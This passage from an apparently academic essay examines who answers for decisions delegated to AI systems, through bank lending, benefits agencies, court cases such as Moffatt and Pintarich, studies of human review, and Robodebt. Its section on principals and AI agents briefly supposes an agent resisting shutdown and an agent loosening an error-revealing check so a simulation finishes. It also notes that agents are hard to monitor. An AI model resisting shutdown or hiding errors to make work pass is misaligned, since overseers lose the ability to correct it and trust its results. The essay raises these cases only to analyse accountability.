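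David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has nothing to reconsider. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the driver is answerable because he had a chance to take precautions beforehand, even though he had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident. They apply this to the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence and declines so many meetings that one of her students goes without supervision. She may not have foreseen this, but she decided what the agent should protect, when it should consult her and how often she would check its work. The student is therefore entitled to an answer from her, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting.

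The same reasoning seems to apply to Ana's bank, which chose its system and could have tested it on people like her. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person overseeing AI agents, not institutions. A bank can answer for a decision only if it gives somebody the job of answering and the information to do it. The answer may also do little for Ana. "We did our best" can be a sufficient reply from the lorry driver, and who must pay compensation is a separate question.

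Kiener thinks AI produces too many answerable people rather than too few, since engineers, testers, compliance staff and users may all meet his condition. Baum and colleagues add that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so a provider and a user can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But having too many answerable people can be as bad for Ana as having none if each refers her to the next. She has good reason to start with the bank, because it chose the system, took her application and can change the outcome.

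Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. There would then be someone to sanction, but if she had no say in how the army chose, tested or used the robot, she could give the victims very few reasons for what it did.

### The choice to delegate

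*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the claim that AI systems cannot themselves be responsible. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) defends it, arguing that a system either has the full capacity to govern itself by norms or has none, and that systems built to optimise have none. It concludes that the responsibility gap is a "mirage", with designers answerable for the architecture, deployers for how they use it and operators for checking its output. The all-or-nothing premise seems doubtful, since children acquire this capacity gradually. But the bank remains answerable whichever paper is right, just as an employer must explain why it hired a reckless driver even if the driver is also to blame.

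If the responsibility gap were real, the delegator would have more to answer for. Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to use weapons when nobody can be responsible for their killings, which is a criticism of the people who decide to use them. An army has to justify sending such a weapon into battle, just as a bank has to justify adopting a lending system whose refusals nobody can explain.

Some delegators might defend the responsibility gap itself, since *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. The hospital might let an AI system choose so that no doctor has to live with having made the choice. That could be a good reason to delegate, but the hospital would still have to explain it to the family of the patient who died.

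### Imperfect delegation

In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), Loi and Spielkamp focus on the people who use the machine, whereas the gap argument focuses on what the machine does. They call delegation ideal if everything the system does serves the user's goals as she intended and she understands how relying on it affects her own beliefs. The user then remains fully responsible, but they describe three ways in which real delegation falls short of this ideal.

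First, responsibility can be distributed. A human resources employee uses software that rates CVs. Her training was poor, her managers encourage her to use the software for every vacancy, and she has no time to assess candidates herself. If the ratings are unfair, her managers share responsibility with her, because their choices led her to rely on the ratings.

In induced acceptance, a person has good reason to use a system that someone else designed for goals that conflict with their own. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do. The company designed it to maximise her screen time, although she would get more out of meeting her friends outside.

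Acceptance through ignorance occurs when a person accepts a system's decision without understanding what the system can do or how it decides. For example, a man on a dating app agrees to an experiment he doesn't understand, and the app pairs him with the woman it rates as his worst possible match. She turns out to be right for him because his ideas about the ideal partner were misguided. He would have turned her down if he had known how the app chose her, so he did not control the choice even though it went well.

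These conditions damage accountability in different ways. If the human resources employee has to justify a rejection, she can truthfully say that the rating seemed fair and that she had no time to do better. But if the software is unreliable for that vacancy and she doesn't know it, she still hasn't given the candidate a good reason for the rejection. The candidate may also have no right to question her managers or the developer, whose choices mattered at least as much as hers.

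The loan officer who signs refusals after two minutes is in much the same position. Blaming her would be unfair and would leave out the people who set the two-minute limit. The bank bought the system, wrote the training and set the workload, so it can answer for things she cannot. A simple points system could cause the same accountability problem without any machine learning. Loi and Spielkamp think the problem comes from delegating to technology in general.

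There are two arguments for requiring accountability in public bodies. The first is that it prevents unethical behaviour. This depends on evidence, and public scrutiny may reach only the few cases that attract the media. The second is that in a self-governing democracy, citizens are entitled to hold public authorities to account even if doing so doesn't improve decisions. If a company's chief executive has sounder principles than the government and builds them into a benefits agency's software without the agency's knowledge, citizens are better off but are no longer governing themselves.

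The two grounds can make different parties answerable. If the aim is to prevent mistakes, the supplier may be the best party to hold to account, because it can fix the software. But if the aim is self-government, the agency must answer, because citizens gave the power to the agency, not to the supplier. The democratic ground does not cover Ana's bank, so the case for holding the bank accountable has to rest on preventing harm and on what the bank owes her.

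### Agency, vicarious liability and *Moffatt*

People acted through others long before computers, and the law has ways to hold them answerable for the results. Under the law of agency, a principal is generally bound by what an agent does within the authority the principal gave. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care.

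Neither rule applies directly to AI systems. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the standard American statement of agency law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations. Vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. But if the system is neither agent nor employee, the obvious alternative is to treat it as the delegator's tool and ask whether the delegator used it carelessly.

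In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website which said that the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

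The decision is well known but narrow. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline might have won if it had taken that care. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. The case would not help Ana much either, because her bank refused her without telling her anything false. She would need to show that the bank had broken some other duty.

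### What principals cannot do to an AI agent

Economists study delegation as a problem of unequal information. The agent knows more than the principal about the agent's actions, and may have different goals. Principals respond by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and imposing penalties. Kolt argues that all of these methods may work badly with AI agents.

A commission gives a human broker a reason to find good deals, but an AI agent has no use for money unless its designers make it care about its own resources. That would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. In many cases, rewards also address the wrong fault, since a customer service agent that gives a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question lacks competence, and a bonus would not make it more competent.

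AI agents are difficult to monitor because they can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. People also buy them to do better than humans, so humans may be poor judges of their work. Other AI agents could monitor them, but may fail in the same ways. Baum and colleagues add that a manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't, but a conversation with an AI agent isn't guaranteed to change how it behaves.

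Penalties are even harder to apply to an AI agent. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue him or damage his reputation. Fines and prison would not deter an AI agent. Its operator can switch it off, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that consequences fall on the people around the system, not on the component that chose the action. Suppose a physics simulation keeps failing, and someone could make it finish by loosening a check that exists to reveal errors. A scientist who knowingly did so would risk her career. An AI agent might predict that the change will hide an error and make it anyway, because its task was to get the simulation to finish.

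According to the paper, a company's liability affects what a system does only if the company turns that liability into limits, independent approval and records before the system acts. On this view, it is only partly right to object that nobody punishes an autopilot either and that holding companies responsible has worked well enough.

The bank is the right party to hold to account because the prospect of paying compensation can change what it does, but can't directly change what its AI system does. Suppose merged credit records cause 20 mistaken refusals a year at Ana's bank, and the ombudsman awards 600 to everyone who complains. A check that would catch the mistakes costs 5,000 a year. If two people complain, the bank pays 1,200 and has no financial reason to buy the check. If all 20 complain, it pays 12,000, and the check is worth buying. Until the bank buys it, the system keeps making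 the same mistakes, however large the awards.

### Limits on delegating public power

An old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, holds that someone with a delegated power may not delegate it further. In private law, according to Kolt, this means that an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach the principal and must protect the principal's interests.

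In public law the maxim protects the legislature's choice of who should decide. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a county council had licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. An English court held the condition unlawful because it gave the board the final say. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, another court upheld a similar condition because the council had kept the power to make exceptions. A benefits agency that stops every payment its supplier's system flags resembles the council in *Ellis*. It would resemble the council in *Mills* only if its officials could overrule the system and had the time and knowledge to do so.

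American law also limits what Congress can delegate. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* explains that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit on matters of major importance. The paper suggests similar limits for governing AI, under which an AI system might research a risk threshold while an accountable person decides whether to adopt it.

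A strict ban on further delegation would make government impossible, since no minister can personally decide every case. English courts resolved this problem in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, an official requisitioned a food factory under a power that belonged to his minister, and the owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was legally the minister's own. Lord Greene justified this by saying that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do, and would have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently.

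It is unclear whether this reasoning extends to software. A minister could answer to Parliament for choosing an unsuitable system, just as she could for choosing an unsuitable official. But an official can use judgement on the minister's behalf, notice that a case is unusual and explain himself later. Legislation sometimes settles the matter. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

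The Australian case of *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how answerability can fail where the law has not settled it. A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to tell Mr Pintarich that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said that it had never decided to waive it. A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act, and that no official had gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as technology does, because decisions can now occur without human mental input.

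The majority's rule has the advantage of stopping a faulty template from giving away public money. But it let the tax office disown its letter, which Air Canada could not do with its chatbot. If a court applied the rule to an automated refusal of benefits, the claimant might have no decision to challenge. She could perhaps ask the court to order the agency to make one, but she would have no benefits while she waited. An agency should not be able to escape review just because none of its staff thought about the case.

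### A chain of three delegations

Suppose Ana claims housing benefit. The law gives an agency the power to decide her claim. The agency hires a contractor to process claims, the contractor lets an AI agent decide them, and the AI agent delegates the fraud checks to another company's agent. That company's agent rates Ana's claim as high-risk because her income is irregular, and the contractor's agent stops her payments.

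When Ana asks why, everyone involved can give her a true but useless answer. The company that ran the check only supplied a score and did not know anyone would lose their rent money because of it. The contractor's agent followed its instructions. The agency no longer handles individual claims.

The agency could lose the ability to answer for decisions as soon as it hires the contractor, if the contract does not let the agency see the files and overrule the results. It would then be in the position of the council that let the film censors decide. The contractor could lose that ability in the way Loi and Spielkamp describe. If the agency pays by the number of claims closed, the contractor's staff have little time to learn what their AI agent is doing and little reason to question it.

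The fraud check is the most dangerous link, because perhaps no human decided to delegate it. Kolt asks when an AI agent should be allowed to appoint a subagent, and whether the subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top. Unless the second question is answered, the other company may never disclose the reason for Ana's score. There may not even be anyone to ask. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent can keep running after its owner dies, and that people can hide their control of one behind anonymous shell companies.

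Information also gets lost even when everyone is honest and easy to find. Suppose each of the three delegations preserves a full record in 80% of cases, independently of the others. The agency will then have a complete record in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of cases. If the system stops 1,000 payments, the agency will be unable to fully explain about 488 of those decisions.

The agency's duty to answer should not shrink when it knows less, because it could then reduce what it owes claimants by adding another contractor. Baum and colleagues do not extend their account to chains like this one, but their point about the research student also applies here. Ana's claim to an answer does not depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what the software did. If the agency can't explain the score, it can still explain why it hired the contractor and whether it allowed the contractor to pass the work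 on. It can also restore her payments while an official decides her claim again. The contractor and the other company may owe explanations as well, but Ana should not have to find them before the agency answers her.

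## Whether accountability improves decisions

Another justification for the requirements is instrumental and depends on predictions about how people behave. On this view, a requirement is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. It can prevent harm by making people more careful before they decide, or by getting mistakes corrected afterwards. For example, an agency that has to answer for every payment its contractors stop has a reason to choose those contractors carefully. The harm a requirement causes includes delay, expense and any new mistakes that reviewers introduce.

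Someone who doubts that Ana has a right to reasons can still accept this justification, if giving reasons stops enough wrongful refusals. But it leaves the requirements hostage to evidence. Suppose a good study showed that officials who review an AI system's benefit decisions make them worse on the whole. Lazar could still say that citizens are entitled to know who authorised the system, and Grant and colleagues could still say that somebody owed the claimant proper consideration. An instrumentalist would have to tell the agency to stop the reviews. (Vredenburgh's argument partly depends on the same evidence, because her right must protect people better than the alternatives would.)

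### When having to justify a decision helps

Psychologists have tested how people's thinking changes when they expect to justify their views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend their views to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown opinions. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that killing is wrong scored 1, while someone who also worried about letting terrible crimes go unpunished scored higher.

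People who wrote first averaged 2.05 if they expected to face someone of unknown views, against 1.56 if they answered to nobody. Among people who had already committed themselves, the same expectation lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, apparently because they spent their effort defending what they had said. People who knew their audience's views before they committed themselves tended to move towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 for a liberal audience and 4.4 for a conservative one, against 4.8 for people who answered to nobody.

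Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the existing research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and made the same distinction. People tend to criticise their own thinking if they learn before deciding that they must answer to an audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after deciding, they tend to rationalise. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his view, for accountability to do so, people must also respect the audience and not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

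The 1989 experiment measured complexity rather than accuracy, and a person can weigh many considerations and still get the answer wrong. Studies of accuracy and bias have found both benefits and harms. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reports that accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic in some experiments, but in others it made people stick with failing investments or pay attention to irrelevant details. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead professionals to stress information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, at the expense of the most accurate information.

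This is a problem for a rule that only requires the bank to send Ana a letter. A loan officer who writes the letter after refusing her is defending a position the bank is already committed to. The officer would probably think harder if she had to record her own assessment before seeing the system's output, and if someone whose opinions she could not guess might later question her about it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on overseeing AI agents, cites an experiment that supports part of this. People relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it, although they preferred designs that did not require this.

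The effect of accountability on a loan officer's decisions also depends on whether she answers for her reasoning or her results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. If a bank judges a loan officer by defaults, she is similarly tempted to refuse every doubtful applicant, because nobody will see which of them would have repaid. But if the bank judges her by how she reasons, she may learn to fill in the form convincingly without reasoning any better.

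### Virginia's checkbox

In Virginia, judges who sentence people for nonviolent felonies receive a risk assessment of the offender. If the score is low, the cover sheet is marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", meaning something other than the usual time in custody. Judges must give written reasons for any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the state widened the guideline range for these offenders to include the alternative punishment as well as the usual sentence. Judges can therefore follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why. Lumbroso uses the programme as an example of oversight in which a human decides every case but nobody can find out the reasons.

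In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The gap barely changed when the researchers used an alternative score that took race into account, to allow for the possibility that Black defendants were riskier than their original scores implied. They also detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration after the state adopted the assessment.

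Part of the explanation may be that judges had goals the score did not measure. Young offenders get higher risk scores because they reoffend more, but the judges tended to be more lenient with them. A judge who departs from the score because she thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance has not mispredicted anything, so her decision should not count as a failure of oversight. The racial gap is much harder to defend in this way.

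Lumbroso does not claim that a duty to give reasons would have narrowed the gap. A judge can rationalise a biased sentence as easily as she can explain a fair one. The study also did not establish that the risk assessment had made the disparity worse, because the estimated change was small and not statistically significant. But without reasons, no one could check a particular sentence. The pattern appeared only when economists analysed the sentences in bulk, which was too late for the people already serving them.

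Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, specific enough for someone else to test. For example, a judge might write that she would have followed the recommendation if the offender had had a job. Anyone could then check this against how she sentenced similar offenders who had jobs. An invented reason would be easier to expose in this form than in a paragraph about the gravity of the offence. It remains unclear whether this requirement would make sentencing fairer.

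### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Many governments rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for this. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasize that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

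Green concludes that the great majority of the evidence is against these policies. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Training and explicit instructions to check the system have not stopped people from deferring to it. He thinks such policies can do harm, because they reassure the public about bad systems and shift blame from the leaders who adopted those systems to front-line staff with little power. He would require agencies to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

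The most careful measurement comes from bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Their only legal aim was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

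A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct, so comparing raw results would make stricter judges look better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved had it released the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, because the data had a gap like the one in the bank's records of applicants it refused in Ana's case. They could make this estimate because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, and the behavior of those defendants indicates how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

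The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seem to have made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

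These results are strong evidence against the assumption that any experienced official will improve on an algorithm. They are weaker evidence about careful review, because the judges generally decided from a report before the hearing, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Ana's reviewer would have a better chance of improving on the algorithm if she could talk to Ana and look at the contract for maintenance work that the system never received.

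Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant has not responded to a claim. They were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant. The study tested AI as an aid to checking legal papers, so it does not show that people can check an AI's own decisions, but it does suggest that better tools can change reviewers' error rates. Lumbroso cites research from 2025 that may indicate what such tools need. Explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

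There are still few good studies of real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithms but that little high-quality research exists on the effects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most work on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual. The argument that human review improves decisions in a benefits office therefore has to rely on evidence from bail courts and laboratories.

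### A simple model of review

A short calculation shows how even a fairly good reviewer can make decisions worse. Let q be the share of the AI system's decisions that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and f the chance that she wrongly reverses a right one. Review then corrects qd of all decisions and spoils (1 − q)f of them. The error rate after review is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f.

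Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of decisions are wrong (q = 5%), and that the reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong decisions (d = 40%) and 5% of the right ones (f = 5%). In every 100 decisions, she corrects two of the five errors but introduces 4.75 new ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 7.75%, although she is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

Review reduces the number of errors only if qd > (1 − q)f, which rearranges to

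d/f > (1 − q)/q.

With q = 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. She could reach this by reversing fewer than about 2.1% of right decisions, or by catching more than 95% of wrong ones. With the same reviewer, review would also help if the AI system were wrong more than about 11% of the time.

An "error" here means a mistake that the file could reveal, such as another person's debts listed as the applicant's. Refusing someone who would have repaid is not by itself an error.

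The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the average correction prevented more than 2.375 times as much harm as the average spoiled decision caused, review would be worthwhile even with the original numbers. That could be true of housing benefit if most corrections kept people from losing their homes and most spoiled decisions gave small sums to people who were not entitled to them.

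The most practical change is to review fewer decisions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and reviews only the decisions that people contest. If people contest 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, the reviewers see 300 wrong decisions and 475 right ones. Nearly 39% of the decisions they see are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions, so the same reviewers now do much more good than harm.

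| Decisions reviewed | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 475 | 775 |
| Contested, with people contesting 60% of wrong and 5% of right decisions | 120 | 24 | 404 |
| Contested, with people contesting 20% of each | 40 | 95 | 555 |

In the last row, people cannot tell whether they have grounds to object, so they contest right and wrong decisions equally often, and review does harm again. This gives the instrumentalist a reason to care about explanations, because people who know why they were refused can contest the decisions that are wrong. But a system that waits for complaints leaves many mistakes unreviewed. In the third row, 200 of the 500 people with wrong decisions never ask for a review. Green objects that such systems put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge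 to act.

Software can also choose which cases are reviewed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on SNAP, the American food-aid programme, and assumes that 80% of the cases the AI flags contain a real error. Reviewing such cases reduces errors as long as d is more than a quarter of f, a condition almost any reviewer could meet. But the AI can miss errors. When it flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence, though its experiment did not observe reviewers at work.

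### Responsibility without a real choice

The model treats d and f as fixed, but they may depend on whether the reviewer feels the decision is hers. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied this with 274 people who each monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but every action in the tenth led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

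The support made participants' decisions more accurate only when it left them a single option, and so nothing to decide. These participants also felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, whose sense of responsibility did not differ significantly between groups.

An instrumentalist could reply that if the single option is best, the human should be removed from the decision. That seems right for a drone whose software is reliably better than its operator, but in this experiment the researchers had made the software perfect. When software is sometimes wrong, somebody has to be willing to reject the last remaining option, and the participants almost never did.

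The results also suggest a way to abuse human review. People felt as responsible with two options as with six, so a designer could offer a reviewer one sensible option and one absurd one, and she might accept the blame for a decision that the system had effectively made. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. They measured how responsible people felt in a simulation with nothing at stake, so their results do not settle who should answer for a real crash, and an organisation that greys out the alternatives still has to explain why it did.

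A reduced sense of responsibility can improve decisions. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. One explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point to the algorithm. Without it, she may detain too many people, because the public can see the crimes of those she releases but never learns which of the people she detained would not have committed one. Accountability for only one kind of mistake can therefore make decisions worse, and part of the remedy is to make the other kind visible.

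### Being heard

Accountability might also benefit people without changing any decision. Green cites studies by Binns and colleagues and by Lee in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Lumbroso cites a study by Colquitt and Rodell in which supervisors' explanations predicted how much employees later trusted them, even after accounting for earlier trust.

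Neither result separates the value of an explanation or a hearing from the value of a good outcome. To do that, researchers have to keep the outcome the same and change only how people are treated. The psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley did this in a 1990 experiment in which students worked towards a target that an experimenter set. Students who could give their opinion only after the target was set judged the procedure fairer than students who had no say, and those who could give it beforehand judged it fairer still. People therefore seem to value a hearing partly for the influence it gives them and partly for its own sake.

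An instrumentalist can count this as a benefit, since humiliation is a harm and respectful treatment relieves it. But it does not follow that people are owed whatever makes them feel fairly treated. The bank could offer every refused applicant a ten-minute call with a sympathetic employee who has no power to change anything. Applicants might well rate the bank more highly, but they would be no better able to correct a mistake. A claimant who has dealt all her life with agencies that give no reasons may not expect or miss them, but she could still be owed them. Surveys of what people value can show what a requirement would do for them, but arguments such as Vredenburgh's or Waldron's are needed to establish whether they have a claim to it.

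Feelings of fairness can even reduce accuracy. If a well-written letter made a wrongful refusal more convincing, as explanations did for an AI's wrong answers, fewer people would object to it. In the 10,000-decision example, if people contested 30% of the wrong decisions instead of 60%, reviewers would correct 60 mistakes instead of 120, and the agency might see the drop in complaints as a sign of success.

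## Duties to give reasons that predate AI law

Many public bodies had a duty to give people reasons for their decisions long before they used AI. If an agency stops Ana's housing benefit, she may be able to demand an explanation under rules that don't mention computers. How much explanation she can demand depends on where she lives and which body made the decision.

### Where public bodies owe reasons

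The European Union has a general duty to give reasons. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community required its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, makes reasons part of a right to good administration, along with a hearing and access to one's file. Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based Automation* explains that the article binds only EU institutions and bodies. National authorities have similar duties when they apply EU law, but these come from general principles that the EU's Court of Justice has developed. The reasons must be more detailed where a court could review the decision more closely, because they are meant to help the person affected judge whether she has grounds for a challenge.

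Public bodies in England have no general duty to give reasons, but the exceptions are wide, as the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales explained in *AI and Public Law* (2025). A statute may require reasons. Judges usually require them for decisions that resemble a court's, and sometimes for other decisions on grounds of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), prisoners serving life sentences wanted to know the Home Secretary's reasons for setting their minimum terms, and the House of Lords held that he must show "how his mind is working". In another case from the same period, a court held that a funding council did not have to explain the grade it gave a dental institute's research, because the grade was purely an academic judgement.

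The duty has two main sources in the United States. Federal agencies must give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts they found with the choice they made, a standard that Pasquale (2025) discusses in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*. The Constitution also forbids government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this protects people who already receive welfare payments, and that an official who ends the payments should state the reasons and the evidence. Someone who hopes for a discretionary grant usually has no such protection.

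None of these duties applies to Ana's bank, because it is private. Pasquale would also excuse public bodies in cases that are both simple and minor. A driver filmed going through a red light needs only a description of what the camera recorded, and an angler who applies online for a fishing licence can wait for a person to review a refusal.

### What the reasons are for

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law. Officials who have to write reasons tend to slow down and avoid outcomes they could not defend, which improves their decisions. Reasons also let the person affected prepare an appeal. They show her respect as someone able to understand and criticise what the state does to her, which matters even when no appeal is possible. Finally, people accept an institution's authority more readily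 when it explains its decisions.

The paper argues that explanations generated by software for the people affected serve only the last purpose, and do so dangerously well. The paper is right that a scoring model does not become more careful because a court may read its output. But the duty to give reasons also puts pressure on the people who choose the model. An agency that must explain 10,000 refusals a year has a reason to pick criteria it can explain in a letter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for some effect on designers and agencies but expect it to be small, and they offer no evidence either way.

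Of the purposes of giving reasons, supporting appeals is the easiest for automated decisions to serve. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object that explanation software typically produces a chart of influential inputs, which is of some use to an engineer but very little to most other people. However, the agency can write the reasons itself. If its software refused Ana because her savings of 17,000 exceed the limit of 16,000, a letter with those two figures is as useful as one from a clerk. If the software used a score that it learned from past cases, the agency can't give such a reason unless an official decides the case again.

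It is harder to say whether an automated decision can show respect. A computer can send a clear letter, which treats Ana as someone who can follow an argument. But Sales thinks people also value being heard by another human, who can empathise with their situation. He also shares Mukundan and colleagues' concern that predictions leave too little room for a person's capacity to change, which a clear letter does not address.

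As for authority, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research showing that the language model GPT-4 wrote coherent explanations even for wrong answers. They also cite evidence that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it includes an empty justification. An agency could therefore gain acceptance it doesn't deserve. Reasons support legitimate authority only if they are true and people can use them to object.

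### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover social security benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with the income she had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the government asked her to explain the difference. If she did not send enough evidence, it treated her as owing a debt, which it could take from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

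The fruit picker from Vredenburgh's discussion shows how this produces a debt. Say she earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. She claims benefits only in the second half and truthfully reports no income. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

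| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Her annual total in the tax records would be the same if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, in which case she would owe A$5,200. The total therefore gave the government a reason to ask about her earnings, but not to demand money. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

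In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

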